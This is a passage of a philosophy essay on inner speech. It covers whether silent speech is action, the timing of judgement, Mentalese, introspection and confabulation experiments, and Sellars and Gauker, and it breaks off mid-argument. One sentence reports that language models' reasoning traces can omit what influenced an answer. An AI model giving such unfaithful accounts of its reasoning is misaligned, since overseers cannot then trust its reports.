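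Harry Frankfurt holds that a movement is an action if the person guides it as it happens. For example, someone opening a door can push harder if it sticks, but she doesn't guide the widening of her pupils in the dark. Inner speech doesn't meet obstacles like a sticking door, so Gregory relies on how guidance feels. People feel that they are guiding their words when they deliberately say "Grass is green" to themselves. He says this feeling is conspicuously missing from the ordinary inner monologue.

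Gregory's remaining argument starts from the idea that actions are things people can try to do. People who try can fail, and sometimes they discover what they were trying to do only by failing. A man may realise that he was trying to put his hand in his pocket only when his thumb catches on his belt. But nobody discovers in this way that they were trying to say something silently. Gregory concludes that people don't try to produce their ordinary inner speech, and suggests that it consists of automatic reactions. Like unbidden memories, these reactions are sensitive to a person's goals and worries but aren't actions.

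The claims about failure look too strong. Someone working out 27 × 14 may get 270, say "260" to herself, and notice the mistake. Gregory could call this a lapse of memory, as he does with forgotten names, but it seems at least as natural to say she misspoke. The claim about feeling is also open to doubt. Seli says that silent speech typically feels fully like our own doing, unless it just comes to us. He and Gregory may therefore disagree mainly about how much inner speech is directed.

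Gregory's arguments would matter beyond the definition of action, because asserting and asking are actions. If most inner speech isn't action, then most of what sounds like silent asserting and asking isn't asserting or asking. Gregory thinks we still treat it as if it were, because otherwise we would experience only the sounds, as happens when someone repeats a shopping list until the words lose their meaning. Frankfort replies that the process of producing speech might supply the meaning, even if the person doesn't treat the words as intentional.

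Munroe gives a newer argument in *Inner Speech, Speech Acts, and the Metaphysics of Language* that doesn't depend on how inner speech feels. People can use inner speech to plan what they will say aloud, and to check and repair their words while speaking. To plan and guide inner speech in the same way, they would need a further "inner-inner speech", which doesn't exist. Gregory points out in *Introduction to the Symposium on Inner Speech* that if planning and guidance are essential to action, then inner speech can't be action. Munroe, however, thinks that people do silently give themselves instructions and ask themselves questions, and he would sooner revise the theories that make such acts depend on intentions.

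The argument may prove less than it seems to. A person can use one piece of inner speech to plan another, as when she tells herself to go through the drawbacks before the benefits. She has no second inner voice to correct each word as it comes, but planning doesn't always require one.

### Replies on behalf of the agent

Frankfort agrees with Gregory about "Spring's starting". But he thinks Gregory has left out the inner speech that people value most, which they use to make up their minds. In the umbrella example, the intention to decide whether to take an umbrella guides all four lines. If someone asked the woman why she had said "Does it look like rain?", she would have a good answer. She could also fail to decide, as people do when they can't choose from a menu. And she can adjust along the way, for instance by checking the forecast when looking at the sky doesn't settle the matter.

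Frankfort also asks where the conscious decision to say "Grass is green" silently comes from. Before a person can carry out that decision, it has to come to mind, presumably in words such as "I'm now going to say 'Grass is green'." Frankfort thinks such a decision comes from deliberate thinking, which Gregory's account doesn't cover, far more often than from a mere reaction. A reaction could still produce one, since the walker in the park might drift from spring to the bulbs she planted and resolve to check her garden.

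Frankfort explains deliberate thinking by distinguishing basic from non-basic actions. A customer attracts a waiter's attention by raising her arm, but she doesn't raise her arm by doing anything else. Raising her arm is therefore a basic action, and attracting the waiter is a non-basic one. For Frankfort, deliberating is a non-basic action, which people perform by silently saying things. They don't need a separate intention for each sentence, just as the customer who intends to attract the waiter doesn't need a separate intention to raise her arm. Automatic systems select the words, but they also work the muscles of the arm.

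The comparison fits the question about rain better than the answer. The customer knows what her arm is about to do, but the woman with the umbrella could not have known that she was about to say "It might rain", because that was what she was trying to find out. Frankish therefore holds that the questions in such an inner dialogue are intentional and the answers are automatic, so reasoning is only partly intentional. Frankfort (2024), in *Inner speech and the nature of conscious thought*, replies that the answers are also intentional, because they help achieve the goal of the episode, and that they seem passive because reasoning is a kind of exploration.

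Exploration is a good description of what such thinking is like. But an event can serve someone's goal without being something she does. When a person takes a sleeping pill, the pill's effect on her brain serves her goal, but it isn't one of her actions. Frankfort makes a strong case that the woman deliberates and asks the question. He needs a further argument to show that answering it is also something she does.

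Marta Jorba's reply to Gregory starts from affordances, which are the opportunities for action that things offer, such as a cup that can be grasped. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Jorba holds that mental states can offer such opportunities too. A vague thought can be put into clear words, and an emotion can be named. On this view, someone who takes such an opportunity by saying something silently is acting. This could cover more of the ordinary monologue than Frankfort's account does, since taking an opportunity requires no plan. But Gregory already allows that inner speech responds to its context, so Jorba must also explain what makes a response to an affordance more than an automatic reaction.

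The question of whether reasoning is something a thinker does may not have a yes-or-no answer. *Why Inner Speech Is Agentially Diminished* (2026) argues that inner speech involves less agency than talking aloud, and that the amount varies between episodes. Inner speech has no listener, so there are no turns to take or social rules to observe. The mechanism may also differ. One possibility, for which evidence is scarce, is that a network for hearing speech, which draws on memory, contributes to the more spontaneous episodes alongside the network for speaking. Another is that a single mechanism produces both kinds of speech, but works more automatically when the speech is silent. Someone about to speak aloud has a plan but must still move her mouth, which gives her a moment to stop. In inner speech, the plan immediately generates the imagined sound, so she has said the words before she can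 reconsider.

### Whether a judgement takes time

The sentence "I will take my umbrella" lasts about a second, and "umbrella" comes after "take". The woman's decision is harder to time, because it would be odd to say that she had made two-fifths of it by the second of the five words.

Peter Geach argued in *Mental Acts* (1957) that a judgement doesn't have successive parts as a sentence does. Suppose that the judgement that it might rain contains one idea of rain and another of possibility. If a thinker had these ideas in turn, losing the first before the second arrived, she would have thought of two things without judging anything about the weather. To make the judgement, she must grasp its whole content together. In "What Do We Think With?", Geach accordingly treats thinking as a series of separate, countable thoughts rather than a stream in which each flows gradually into the next. In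 the umbrella case, the thinker would have the thought that it might rain and then make a decision, and neither would unfold over time as its sentence does.

Geach argues convincingly that a judgement isn't built up word by word, but this doesn't show that it is instantaneous. The notes of a chord sound together, and the chord can last for several seconds. Similarly, a thinker might grasp the whole content at once and keep it in mind while saying the words. The argument therefore leaves open whether the judgement comes before the sentence, during it or at the end.

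Gilbert Ryle thought it was a mistake to look for an inner event of concluding. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he distinguishes verbs that describe what a person is doing from verbs that describe success in it. A runner who wins a race doesn't run and then perform a second act called winning. Concluding is similar. It resembles arriving at the end of a journey, and a traveller can't be halfway through arriving. Ryle mocks the idea of an inner event of concluding by asking whether the breakfast bell could stop a man partway between his premises and his conclusion.

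On this view, the woman spends time wondering about the weather and looking at the sky, and when she concludes that it might rain, she has arrived. We don't need to look for another process between her last look and her answer. Ryle's comparison explains well why it sounds silly to ask how long a judgement took. It does less to explain what makes this an arrival. She could say "I will take my umbrella" while still wavering, in which case she wouldn't have decided. Ryle would probably look to what she is now ready to do, such as reach for the umbrella without further thought. That is a reasonable test, but it moves attention away from the moment when she says the words.

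In *The Mind's Construction* (2013), Matthew Soteriou argues that conscious thinking can be an activity extended in time even though the judgements made during it are not. He accepts that an act of judging doesn't unfold in stages, but holds that it can have a vehicle that does, such as the silent saying of a sentence. The saying, which carries the judgement, is part of the person's stream of consciousness and has a beginning and an end.

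In the umbrella example, this would mean that the woman decides *in* saying "I will take my umbrella", not in a separate event. There may be no good answer to which word she decides at. Someone who promises aloud to pay ten pounds doesn't promise at the word "ten", yet the promise isn't a hidden event that accompanies the sentence. However, people promise by speaking, whereas they can evidently judge without saying anything. If the same judgement could have occurred without the sentence, it is less clear why we should date it by the sentence when there is one.

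### Whether the thought comes before the words

In his 2024 thesis, Frankfort takes the comparison with speaking much further. He argues that when thinking involves language, producing the utterance helps to determine what the thought is, and no complete thought exists in the person's head before she speaks. He concludes that such a thought is an action, an inner speech act by which someone reaches a decision or solves a problem, rather than an object she first has and then puts into words.

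The woman in the example begins with an intention to decide about the umbrella, and this intention guides what she says. It can't already contain "I will take my umbrella", or she would have nothing left to decide. She decides as she says the sentence. Frankfort's earlier paper described this using Jennifer Hornsby's idea that speakers voice their thoughts directly. He takes this to mean that the person does one thing, which we can describe either as uttering the words or as thinking the thought. If she stops to search for a better word, she is deliberating further, about how to put it.

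Frankfort's point about intention shows only that she can't have *intended* in advance to reach exactly that decision. A thought might still have formed, complete and unintended, just before she put it into words, which is roughly what Strawson's picture suggests. To rule this out, Frankfort needs his further claim that speaking helps to make the content, and speaking could do that to a greater or lesser degree. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, José Luis Bermúdez holds that a thought can become more precise while someone produces the inner sentence that expresses it. He and Frankfort agree that the thought needn't be finished when the sentence begins. But Bermúdez still takes the completed sentence to express a thought, and doesn't identify the thought with the act of saying it.

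Different episodes of thinking may also work differently. Jorba, in *Do we know what we think before saying it to ourselves?*, describes three possibilities. Someone may have a definite thought without any words. She may have such a thought and then put it into words, which lets her know it in a new way, much as naming an emotion can. Or the inner sentence may itself be the thought, with nothing definite before it. Frankfort can accept wordless thoughts, since his thesis concerns only thinking that involves language. He can't easily accept the second possibility, in which a finished thought comes first and the same thought is then put into words. Jorba describes this case in enough detail to show that it is coherent, though she doesn't claim to have shown how often it occurs.

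Suppose the phone rings when the woman has got as far as "I will take my", and she picks up the umbrella on her way to answer it. She seems to have already decided, as Geach's argument allows and Frankfort's thesis seems to forbid, though Frankfort could say that she decided by picking it up. Now suppose that nothing interrupts her and she says, "I will take my umb— no, my raincoat." Here she seems to be making up her mind as she talks. If she had already decided before she began the sentence, she must have immediately changed her mind. Both cases are easy to imagine.

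Even in the second case, something made "umbrella" come to mind before "raincoat". Frankfort attributes word choice to automatic systems that the person doesn't control. If those systems work from only a vague inclination to stay dry, saying the sentence may well have turned that inclination into a decision. If they work from something that already specifies that she will take the umbrella, the decision existed before the words.

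## Do inner words only report thinking that happens elsewhere?

The woman who breaks off "umbrella" and says "raincoat" may have decided on the umbrella before she had any words for it. If so, the decision must have taken some form other than an English sentence. Many defenders of the report view think it was a sentence in Fodor's language of thought. They take their account of how thoughts turn into words from the psycholinguist Willem Levelt.

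### Thinking in Mentalese

On Fodor's hypothesis, thinking consists of operations on symbols in the brain, much as a computer calculates by operating on strings of ones and zeros. The symbols belong to a language called Mentalese and combine into sentences as words do, but we are no more aware of them than of our neurons. When someone judges that ten 27s make 270, a Mentalese sentence with that content occurs in her, and her mind uses it in whatever she works out next. When she reasons, her mind turns some of these sentences into others by rules that depend on how the symbols are arranged.

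Fodor argued for this partly from the way children learn their first language. He thought a child learns the word "dog" by guessing what it applies to and checking the guess against what adults say. To guess that it applies to dogs, she must already be able to think about dogs, and she can't yet do that in English. The argument is hard to accept in full, because by the same reasoning nobody could learn the word "carburettor" without already having the means to think about carburettors. Many philosophers have concluded that children don't learn every word by guessing and checking.

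A later argument starts from the fact that anyone who can think that Ann is taller than Bob can also think that Bob is taller than Ann. We should expect this if thoughts consist of symbols that the mind can rearrange. But English sentences also have parts that people can rearrange, so the argument supports a language-like medium of thought without showing that this medium differs from the language people speak.

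Ambiguity is a better reason to separate thought from inner words. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses the sentence "Jane's cup is full", which could be about the cup Jane owns, the one she is using or the one she wants, and could mean that it is full of tea, air or coins. Someone who silently says this sentence usually has one of these meanings in mind, so her thought is more definite than her words, and the words can't be the whole thought. They could still be part of it, just as a note saying "Tuesday, usual place" can be part of an arrangement when the two people who made it remember the rest.

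The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that if our thoughts take place in Mentalese, inner speech seems able at most to express them. This follows only if *all* our thoughts take place in Mentalese. Someone might do most of her thinking in Mentalese and still do some steps in English, just as someone who speaks Spanish in daily life may still count in the language she learned at school. Fodor's Mentalese hypothesis makes the report view possible, but defenders of that view need a further reason to believe that the English words come too late to affect the reasoning.

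### From message to inner voice

Levelt's 1989 model of ordinary speech may seem to supply that reason. Suppose the person who has worked out 27 × 14 is about to tell someone the answer.

She starts with a message, which is what she wants to get across. It consists of concepts, not words. In the next step, formulation, she finds words that fit the message and gives them a grammatical structure. She then retrieves the sounds of the words and assembles a sound plan with syllables and stresses. The last step, articulation, turns the plan into movements of the lips and tongue, and the other person hears "It's three hundred and seventy-eight."

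The linguist Ray Jackendoff, who uses Levelt's model in *An Exchange on Linguistic Accounts of Inner Speech* (Jackendoff and Lobina 2020), says that inner speech differs from speech aloud mainly in leaving out or inhibiting the step from the sound plan to movement. On this account, the silent words "so 378" are the third stage in a series that begins with the thought.

Slips of the tongue are some of the evidence that speakers arrange words in one step and sounds in another. People sometimes exchange whole words, as in "put the oven in the cake", and sometimes only sounds, as in "par cark" for "car park". Exchanged words usually belong to the same part of speech and can be far apart, whereas exchanged sounds mostly come from neighbouring words.

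Levelt held, however, that people speak incrementally. A speaker can start putting the first part of a message into words while she is still working out the rest, which is why people can begin sentences they don't know how to finish. The woman with the umbrella could therefore have had a message for "I will take" while still choosing what to take. Each piece of content comes before its own words, but the decision may not be complete until the sentence is.

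Levelt's model describes how a message becomes a sentence, but it also leaves open what produced the message. Someone who tells a friend the time already knows what she wants to say, but someone who asks herself whether it might rain is still trying to find out, and the model begins only after she has found out. If an earlier inner sentence helped to produce the message, that sentence was an effect of one thought and a cause of the next.

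Some philosophers accept Levelt's steps but deny that the thought occurs in another medium. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Nikola Kompa counts any inner episode that makes substantial use of the speech production system as inner speech, whether or not it reaches the stage of sounds. She also rejects the language of thought. In her view, an unconscious thought with grammatical structure is already inner speech, and the words a person notices are only its finished form. This is partly a decision about how to use the term, but it also reflects the fact that Levelt's model orders the steps without showing that the first belongs to a different system from the others.

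### Whether only the sound is conscious

Jackendoff goes further than Levelt's model requires. He holds that when people talk, aloud or silently, they are conscious only of the sounds. In his account, a sentence has a sound structure, a grammatical structure and a conceptual structure (its meaning), and the mind links the three. Reasoning takes place in conceptual structure, which is entirely unconscious.

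He illustrates how meaning goes beyond words with a remark that one waiter might make to another: "The ham sandwich over in the corner wants more coffee." Both waiters know that this is about a customer, although no word in the sentence refers to one. It would be pointless to ask whether the speaker meant the person who ordered the sandwich or the person eating it.

Jackendoff gives two arguments that this meaning is unconscious. First, if we were conscious of the structure of meanings, we should be able to describe it. People can easily count the syllables in a sentence or notice that it rhymes, but even specialists can't agree on how to analyse the simplest meanings. Second, he compares two unusual cases. A string of nonsense such as "otkin adarab utal" sounds like language although it means nothing. When a word is on the tip of someone's tongue, she has the meaning but not the sound. If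 a friend suggests "salacious", she can tell it's the wrong word, so the meaning must be in her mind. But Jackendoff says she is conscious only of a blank, and perhaps of a feeling that some meaning is there. He concludes that sound alone gives the experience of language its form.

The first argument seems weak. Someone can be conscious of a friend's face without being able to say which features she recognises it by. Similarly, she could be conscious of what a sentence means without knowing how to analyse it. The second argument is better, but William James thought that the gap left by one forgotten name feels different from the gap left by another. If he was right, we are conscious of more than a general feeling of meaning.

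Jackendoff needs that feeling to explain why we don't experience our inner speech as noise. He proposes that the brain marks a string of sounds as meaningful if it has a conceptual structure attached. Similar marks record whether speech comes from outside and whether the person controls it. When someone deliberately says "Grass is green" to herself, the words are marked "internal" and "self-controlled", while an unbidden "Spring's starting" would be marked only "internal". Someone who hears voices is producing unbidden inner speech and marking it as external. On this proposal, people can feel that their inner words mean something, and feel in control of them, without being conscious of what does the reasoning.

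He also argues that a string of speech sounds "is made of the wrong units for supporting reasoning." The argument has some force, since nothing in the sound of "three hundred and seventy-eight" makes it greater than "three hundred and seventy", and a Japanese speaker gets the same result with different sounds. But written digits are only marks on paper, and people do long multiplication by following rules about where to put them. Some people multiply seven by four by silently starting "seven fours are" and letting the rest of the rhyme come. That may be association rather than inference, but it is a step in the calculation, and it seems to be done in words.

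Jackendoff thinks inner words help people reason. He compares the sound of a sentence to a handle. Because a person can attend to the sound, she can recall the thought attached to it, compare that thought with others and question it. He thinks people couldn't have acquired the number system, the rules of games or philosophy without this support. He therefore combines the report view with the aid view, holding that reasoning happens in conceptual structure but that people would do much less of it without words.

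Lobina, who replies to him in the same exchange, thinks it is a mistake to give inner speech even this role in slow, deliberate reasoning. He appeals to Noam Chomsky's observation that what people say suits their circumstances without being a fixed response to them. Presumably he worries that if nothing reliably determines which words come next, they can't be the mechanism that guides reasoning. That would count against a theory on which one inner sentence automatically triggers the next, but much less against Jackendoff's view that conceptual structure guides reasoning.

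### What introspection can't show

Jackendoff expects people to resist his view, because it certainly seems to them that they reason in words. In 1996 Carruthers used this impression as evidence. As Vicente and Martinez Manrique describe his argument, introspection shows that people sometimes think in a natural language, and we should trust introspection on this point.

The philosopher Edouard Machery (2004), in *You Don't Know How you Think*, argues that this confuses the content of a mental state with its vehicle. When "dogs are mammals" goes through someone's head, she has an image of how the sentence sounds or of what it is like to say it. The sentence is the image's content. The image need not be made of English to represent an English sentence, just as a photograph need not be made of feathers to represent a duck. Through introspection she can learn which sentence the image represents,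 but not what her brain uses to represent that sentence or to think about dogs.

This is a good objection to the 1996 argument, but it doesn't support the report view. Many people feel that a thought comes to them before the words for it, but this feeling is also introspective. If introspection can't reveal the vehicle of inner speech, it can't reveal that the earlier thought was in Mentalese either. Machery's point also doesn't show that the image plays no part in reasoning. Someone who calculates with imagined soroban beads has only an image of an abacus, but she still uses that image to get the answer.

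### Reading one's own mind

Carruthers now agrees that introspection doesn't reveal the format of thought, and he no longer thinks people can introspect their judgements. *How we know our own minds* (Carruthers 2009) compares four accounts of how people know what they think. In three of them, people can introspect attitudes such as beliefs and decisions. Carruthers defends the fourth, in which people learn about their own attitudes with the faculty they use to work out what others think.

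On this account, the person in the example of the sum first judges unconsciously that the total is 378. The judgement produces a message, which her speech system turns into an imagined sound. Her comprehension system then interprets this sound much as it would interpret somebody else's remark. Langland-Hassan and Vicente explain that, for Carruthers, the mind gathers everything it finds out about the utterance, including the voice, the meaning and whether the tone is sincere or sarcastic, into a single "event file". The contents of the file become available to the rest of the mind, and so become conscious together. Carruthers differs here from Jackendoff, who leaves the meaning out of consciousness. Finally, her mindreading faculty uses the file and any other relevant information to infer that she has judged the total to be 378.

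The other evidence can matter a lot. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, a shopper sees herself lingering over a box of cereal and may use this, together with what she is saying to herself, to work out what she is deciding. An onlooker who could hear her inner speech would be in nearly the same position. She draws the conclusion so quickly that she doesn't notice doing it, and it seems to her that she just knows what she is deciding.

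On this theory, nobody is ever directly aware of judging anything. In *Conscious experience versus conscious thought*, Carruthers says only that there might be no such thing as conscious judging. He has a separate argument, about the role of the words rather than our knowledge of them, that an inner sentence doesn't do what a judgement does.

Many philosophers think this puts people too far from their own thoughts. When someone says to herself "I'll take the umbrella", she doesn't seem to be gathering evidence about herself as she would about another person. The Stanford Encyclopedia reports Johannes Roessler's alternative, that she knows what she is thinking in the way she knows what she is doing. Someone making tea can say so without first watching her hands. This is an attractive account of inner speech that a person directs, such as a question she asks herself. It fits less well with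 words that simply come to her, and the previous examples suggest that many do.

Alex Byrne's account requires less interpretation than Carruthers's. Byrne's rule is that if the inner voice speaks about something, you should believe that you are thinking about it. Someone who follows this rule will very rarely go wrong, but she learns only the topic of her thought. From the words "it might rain", she can conclude that she is thinking about rain, but not whether she has judged that it might rain or is trying out the idea. Carruthers's theory is about knowing which of these she is doing, and if he is right, people should sometimes be mistaken about it.

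### Explanations after the fact

Carruthers supports his theory with studies in which people confidently misdescribe their own minds. The most famous collection is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), which concludes that people may have little or no direct introspective access to their higher mental processes.

In one of their studies, 52 shoppers compared four pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best. The pairs were identical, but the shoppers favoured those further to the right. From left to right, the pairs got 12, 17, 31 and 40 per cent of the choices. When the experimenters asked for reasons, shoppers mentioned things like the knit or the sheerness, and nobody mentioned position. The experimenters then asked directly whether position could have affected the choice, and nearly everyone said no.

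In another study, students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions they thought were unrelated. Those who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to name Tide when asked for a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of related answers rose from 10 to 20 per cent. The students remembered the word pairs but seldom thought of them as the reason for their answers. They said Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

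Nisbett and Wilson also describe a much older experiment by Norman Maier. People had to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to reach one while holding the other. The solution was to attach a weight to one cord and swing it. Maier walked past people who were stuck and set a cord swinging as if by accident. Most of them then solved the problem within 45 seconds, but fewer than a third mentioned his hint when he asked how they had got the idea. One participant, a psychology professor, instead described a vivid image of monkeys swinging through trees.

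Nisbett and Wilson argue that when people are asked what caused their behaviour, they think of something that would plausibly cause it rather than looking inside themselves. As evidence, they point out that people who only hear a description of an experiment tend to give the same explanations as the participants. Both groups are right when the plausible cause is also the real one.

*Subjects' access to cognitive processes* (1981) criticises this evidence. Nisbett and Wilson had drawn selectively on the earlier research, and participants may have been responding to cues about what the experimenters wanted to hear. A shopper asked why she chose a pair of stockings will probably assume that the pairs differ and that she ought to have a reason. The agreement between participants and observers is also hard to interpret, because an observer can guess correctly what a participant knows directly.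 For example, a stranger can correctly guess that a man ate because he was hungry, but this doesn't show that the man was guessing too.

These studies are also limited as evidence about *reasoning*. Being on the right influenced which stockings shoppers chose, but no shopper took it as a reason to prefer a pair. Like the spilt coffee in Plantinga's example, it was a cause and not a premise. "Ocean–moon" likewise made "Tide" come to mind more easily without supporting any conclusion. A person could know exactly what she had inferred from what and still miss such influences. The experimenters found the effect of the word pairs by comparing groups, but a student could not compare his answer with the one he would have given without the pairs.

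Peter Wason and Jonathan Evans came closer to testing whether people know their own reasoning. In 1975 they used Wason's selection task, in which four cards each have a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose the visible sides are B, D, 3 and 6, and the rule is "If there is a B on one side, there is a 3 on the other." Participants choose the cards they must turn over to find out whether the rule is true. The right answer is B and 6, because only a card with a B and no 3 would break the rule. Most people choose B and 3, or only B.

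Wason and Evans also gave people a rule with a "not" in it: "If there is a B on one side, there is *not* a 3 on the other." Here B and 3 are the right cards, and most people chose them. They seemed to understand the logic very well, writing that a B on the back of the 3 would prove the rule false. But when the same people had the rule without "not", they tended to choose B and 3 again, now explaining that a B on the back of the 3 would prove the rule *true*. If the first explanation had described how they chose, the insight should have helped them with the other rule, and it mostly didn't. A simpler explanation is that they chose the cards the rule mentioned and then found a justification.

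In a follow-up, Evans and Wason told each group that a different common answer was correct and asked them to explain why. People justified whichever answer they were given, even when it was wrong, and were highly confident in their reasons.

Choice blindness experiments ask people to explain a choice they never made. In 2005 Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which they found more attractive. Each person saw fifteen pairs, and on three of them the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed the switch at the time on only 13 per cent of these trials. Even counting those who said later that they had suspected something, people detected no more than 26 per cent of the switches.

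People explained choices they hadn't made with about as much confidence and detail as choices they had. Some mentioned features of the face in front of them that the face they had chosen lacked. IAI's *Introspection is an illusion created by the brain*, a magazine article on such findings, gives the example of someone who praised "those nice earrings" when the chosen face had none. The article concludes that people's justifications must be improvised, because explanations based on true introspection would have differed between the two cases.

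That is clearly right about the switched trials, but it doesn't follow for the others. An explanation that sounds genuine may be made up, but some explanations may still be genuine. Someone who says she chose a face for its smile may be remembering what she thought a few seconds earlier, even if she would have sounded the same while making it up.

Most of these mistakes concern *why* people did something. Carruthers needs cases in which people are wrong about what they are judging or deciding now. He can point to patients whose surgeons had cut the connection between the brain's two hemispheres to treat epilepsy. When researchers flashed the word "walk" so that only the right hemisphere received it, one patient stood up and began to leave. Asked where he was going, he said he wanted to get a Coke. His left hemisphere, which handled most of his speech, had no access to the instruction. He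 was explaining his behaviour as a bystander might, but it seemed to him that he was stating his intention. This is a striking example of the error Carruthers describes, though it doesn't show how often people with intact brains make it.

### Talking while thinking

In nearly all these experiments, people explained what they had done after finishing a task. The psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in 1980 that this differs greatly from thinking aloud, in which people say whatever comes to mind while they are working.

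They supposed that people can report what they are attending to, because it is in short-term memory. If it is already in words, as "270" is for someone doing a sum by silent speech, saying it aloud takes almost no extra work. If it is an image, the person must put it into words, which takes time but need not change the course of her thinking. Asking her to *explain* each step does change what she is doing, because she has to look for connections and reasons that she might otherwise never have considered. When she is questioned afterwards, she has forgotten some of what she attended to and may fill the gap with a plausible guess.

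On this account, Nisbett and Wilson asked participants for things they could hardly have reported. The shoppers had presumably never attended to the influence of position, so it was never in short-term memory. If they had talked as they went along the table, they might have said "this one's a bit rough" or "I like the last one". Those words could have been a good record of what they noticed, but nobody would have learned from them that position mattered.

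Thinking aloud would be of little use if it disrupted the thinking. Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best tested this in a 2011 meta-analysis, *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* They combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked during a task with people who did it silently. Thinking aloud had almost no effect on performance, with an average correlation of −0.03, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. People who had to describe or explain what they were doing performed better than those who stayed silent. Talking of any kind tended to slow people down.

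The result for thinking aloud supports the method, but a defender of any of the three views can accept it. Voicing the words should change little whether people are already reasoning in silent words or the words only express thoughts that occur elsewhere. The result rules out the idea that talking usually spoils reasoning. It doesn't show that what people say is complete, since someone can leave out half of what she is thinking and still do the task just as well.

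The effect of explaining is harder to fit with a pure report view. If words came only after the thinking was over, asking people for more of them shouldn't improve their answers. One could reply that the request makes people think more, and that the extra thinking, in Mentalese, improves the answers. That may well be true, but then asking for words changes what people think, and the words are no longer just a report made at the end.

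Describing something in words can also make it harder to recognize. Vicente and Martinez Manrique describe experiments in which participants watched a video of a person they would later have to identify. Some then described the person, while others read an unrelated text for the same amount of time. Those who had described the person were worse at picking the person out of a line-up. Perhaps they relied on their words at the expense of what they had seen. Whatever the mechanism, describing the person did more than report a memory and leave it unchanged.

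Evans's later work gives some reason for caution about words spoken *during* a task. In a 1996 version of the selection task, people used a mouse to point at whichever card they were considering. They spent much longer on the cards they went on to choose than on the others. Evans took this to mean that the cards mentioned in the rule had attracted them at once, and that they spent the remaining time finding reasons for a choice they had in effect already made. If so, someone thinking aloud could sincerely voice a string of reasons as they occurred to her, even if none of them led to her answer. Others might say that people spent longer on those cards because they were still deciding.

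What the words are about therefore matters as well as when they come. "I chose the 3 because it could prove the rule false" is a claim about the speaker's own reasoning, and the evidence from Wason, Evans and Johansson shows that people can sincerely make such claims and be wrong. Researchers have found something similar in language models, whose traces can leave out what influenced an answer. But when someone silently says "270" in the middle of a sum, she is making a claim about a number, not about how she is calculating, so it can't be a confabulation like the shoppers'. Evidence that people misreport their reasoning doesn't settle whether words like "270" help to carry it out.

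Recording what people say aloud won't by itself show whether inner words only report thinking that happens elsewhere. If someone says "260" aloud and ends up with the wrong answer, 368, the word may have caused the error. Or she may first have made the mistake in some other medium, and that mistake then produced both the word and the answer.

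## Can words in the head themselves be judgements and steps of reasoning?

A defender of the constitutive view has to argue either that no judgement comes before the inner word or that the word itself does what a judgement does. The speaker in Plato's *Sophist* asserts that thinking is the soul's conversation with itself, without arguing for it. The modern arguments owe more to the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars.

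### Sellars on thoughts as inner sentences

In *Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind* (1956), Sellars imagines a community whose members can talk about public objects and about what one another's words mean, but have no notion of inner thoughts. One of them, Jones, notices that people often behave intelligently while saying nothing. He proposes that episodes resembling spoken sentences go on inside people even when they are silent, and that when people speak their minds, these episodes cause what they say. The others learn the theory from him, and in time they can report their own inner episodes without first checking how they are behaving.

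The inner episodes Jones posits resemble speech in having meanings and in following from or contradicting one another, not in being sounds made by a hidden tongue. Sellars therefore explains how a thought can be about something by comparing it with a sentence. Rosenthal defends the opposite order of explanation. He holds that every meaningful speech act expresses a thought, so the thought must come first, and that people often think without speaking. Roderick Chisholm had made a similar objection in his published correspondence with Sellars, writing that thoughts would be about things even if there were no language.

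In Jones's theory, an inner episode also comes before the spoken sentence, so we can't use it to show that speech comes first on any particular occasion. The theory doesn't specify a medium either, and would still be true if everyone's inner episodes were in Mentalese. Sellars gives a reason to think thoughts are like sentences, but anyone who claims they are *English* sentences needs a further argument.

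### Whether all conceptual thought is inner speech

Gauker has tried to supply one. He opposes the picture he calls Lockean, on which people first have conceptual thoughts and then use speech to make them known. Conceptual thought here means thinking of things as belonging to kinds, such as thinking that an animal is a platypus, and Gauker contrasts it with thinking in images. His case, in the version he defended in 2011 and 2018, runs roughly as follows:

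1. Inner speech is not the voice people seem to hear. It consists of silent states of the brain that are themselves words of a natural language, and the imagined voice only represents them.
2. These states can occur without the voice, so someone who thinks without hearing words may still be thinking in words.
3. People can speak usefully to one another without first having a conceptual thought for the speech to express.
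4. There is therefore no need to suppose that conceptual thought ever occurs in a medium other than natural language.

Gauker's view depends mostly on the claim that speech is useful. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks we speak whenever there's no reason not to, because of the good it tends to do. One person's remark gets another to reflect on what he has experienced and to say something useful in return. Suppose two people are carrying a sofa through a doorway and one says "up a bit". The other now pictures the sofa differently and lifts his end. Images and words are plausibly enough here, but a remark such as "platypuses lay eggs, so some mammals do" seems to call for more than a change in what the listener pictures. Even if Gauker can explain this remark too, he will have shown that we don't need another medium of conceptual thought, not that there isn't one.

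Separating inner speech from the imagined voice also makes the theory difficult to test. If someone repeats "the, the, the" while multiplying 27 by 14 and still gets the right answer, Gauker can say that the silent words continued without their usual imagery. The theory treats the "270" that a person seems to hear as an image of a step in her reasoning, not the step itself. The image is partly false, since it represents the brain state as having a sound.

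Munroe, in *Talking to Ourselves*, argues more narrowly that conceptual thinking draws on perception and action as well as language, and that words are its only medium in special cases. His main example is whole numbers. People can't see or handle the prime number 523 as they can a dog. Munroe argues that they can't think about exact numbers like this, or calculate with them, until they acquire a numeric code, such as English number words, with rules for building expressions for ever larger numbers. He concludes that people think about numbers by silently using the code.

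If he is right, people often do the thinking in the sum in inner words. But people who calculate with imagined soroban beads seem to use a different code, even if they learned number words first. Needing a language to learn a concept also doesn't mean needing it every time you use the concept. A person might need English to learn what 523 is and afterwards think of it in some other way. Munroe's conclusion requires the stronger claim that she always thinks of it in English.

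### Kompa and the speech production system

In *Inner Speech and ‘Pure’ Thought*, Kompa (2023) gives two arguments that people sometimes think in language. One relies on her broad definition of inner speech, which requires the speech production system to get at least as far as the lemma. In later versions of Levelt's model, a speaker first selects a lexical concept (a concept that a word can express) and then retrieves a lemma, an entry that gives the word's grammatical properties but not its sound. For example, a German speaker who has retrieved the lemma for *Brücke* (bridge) has the noun's feminine gender but may not yet have its sounds.

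Her argument has four steps:

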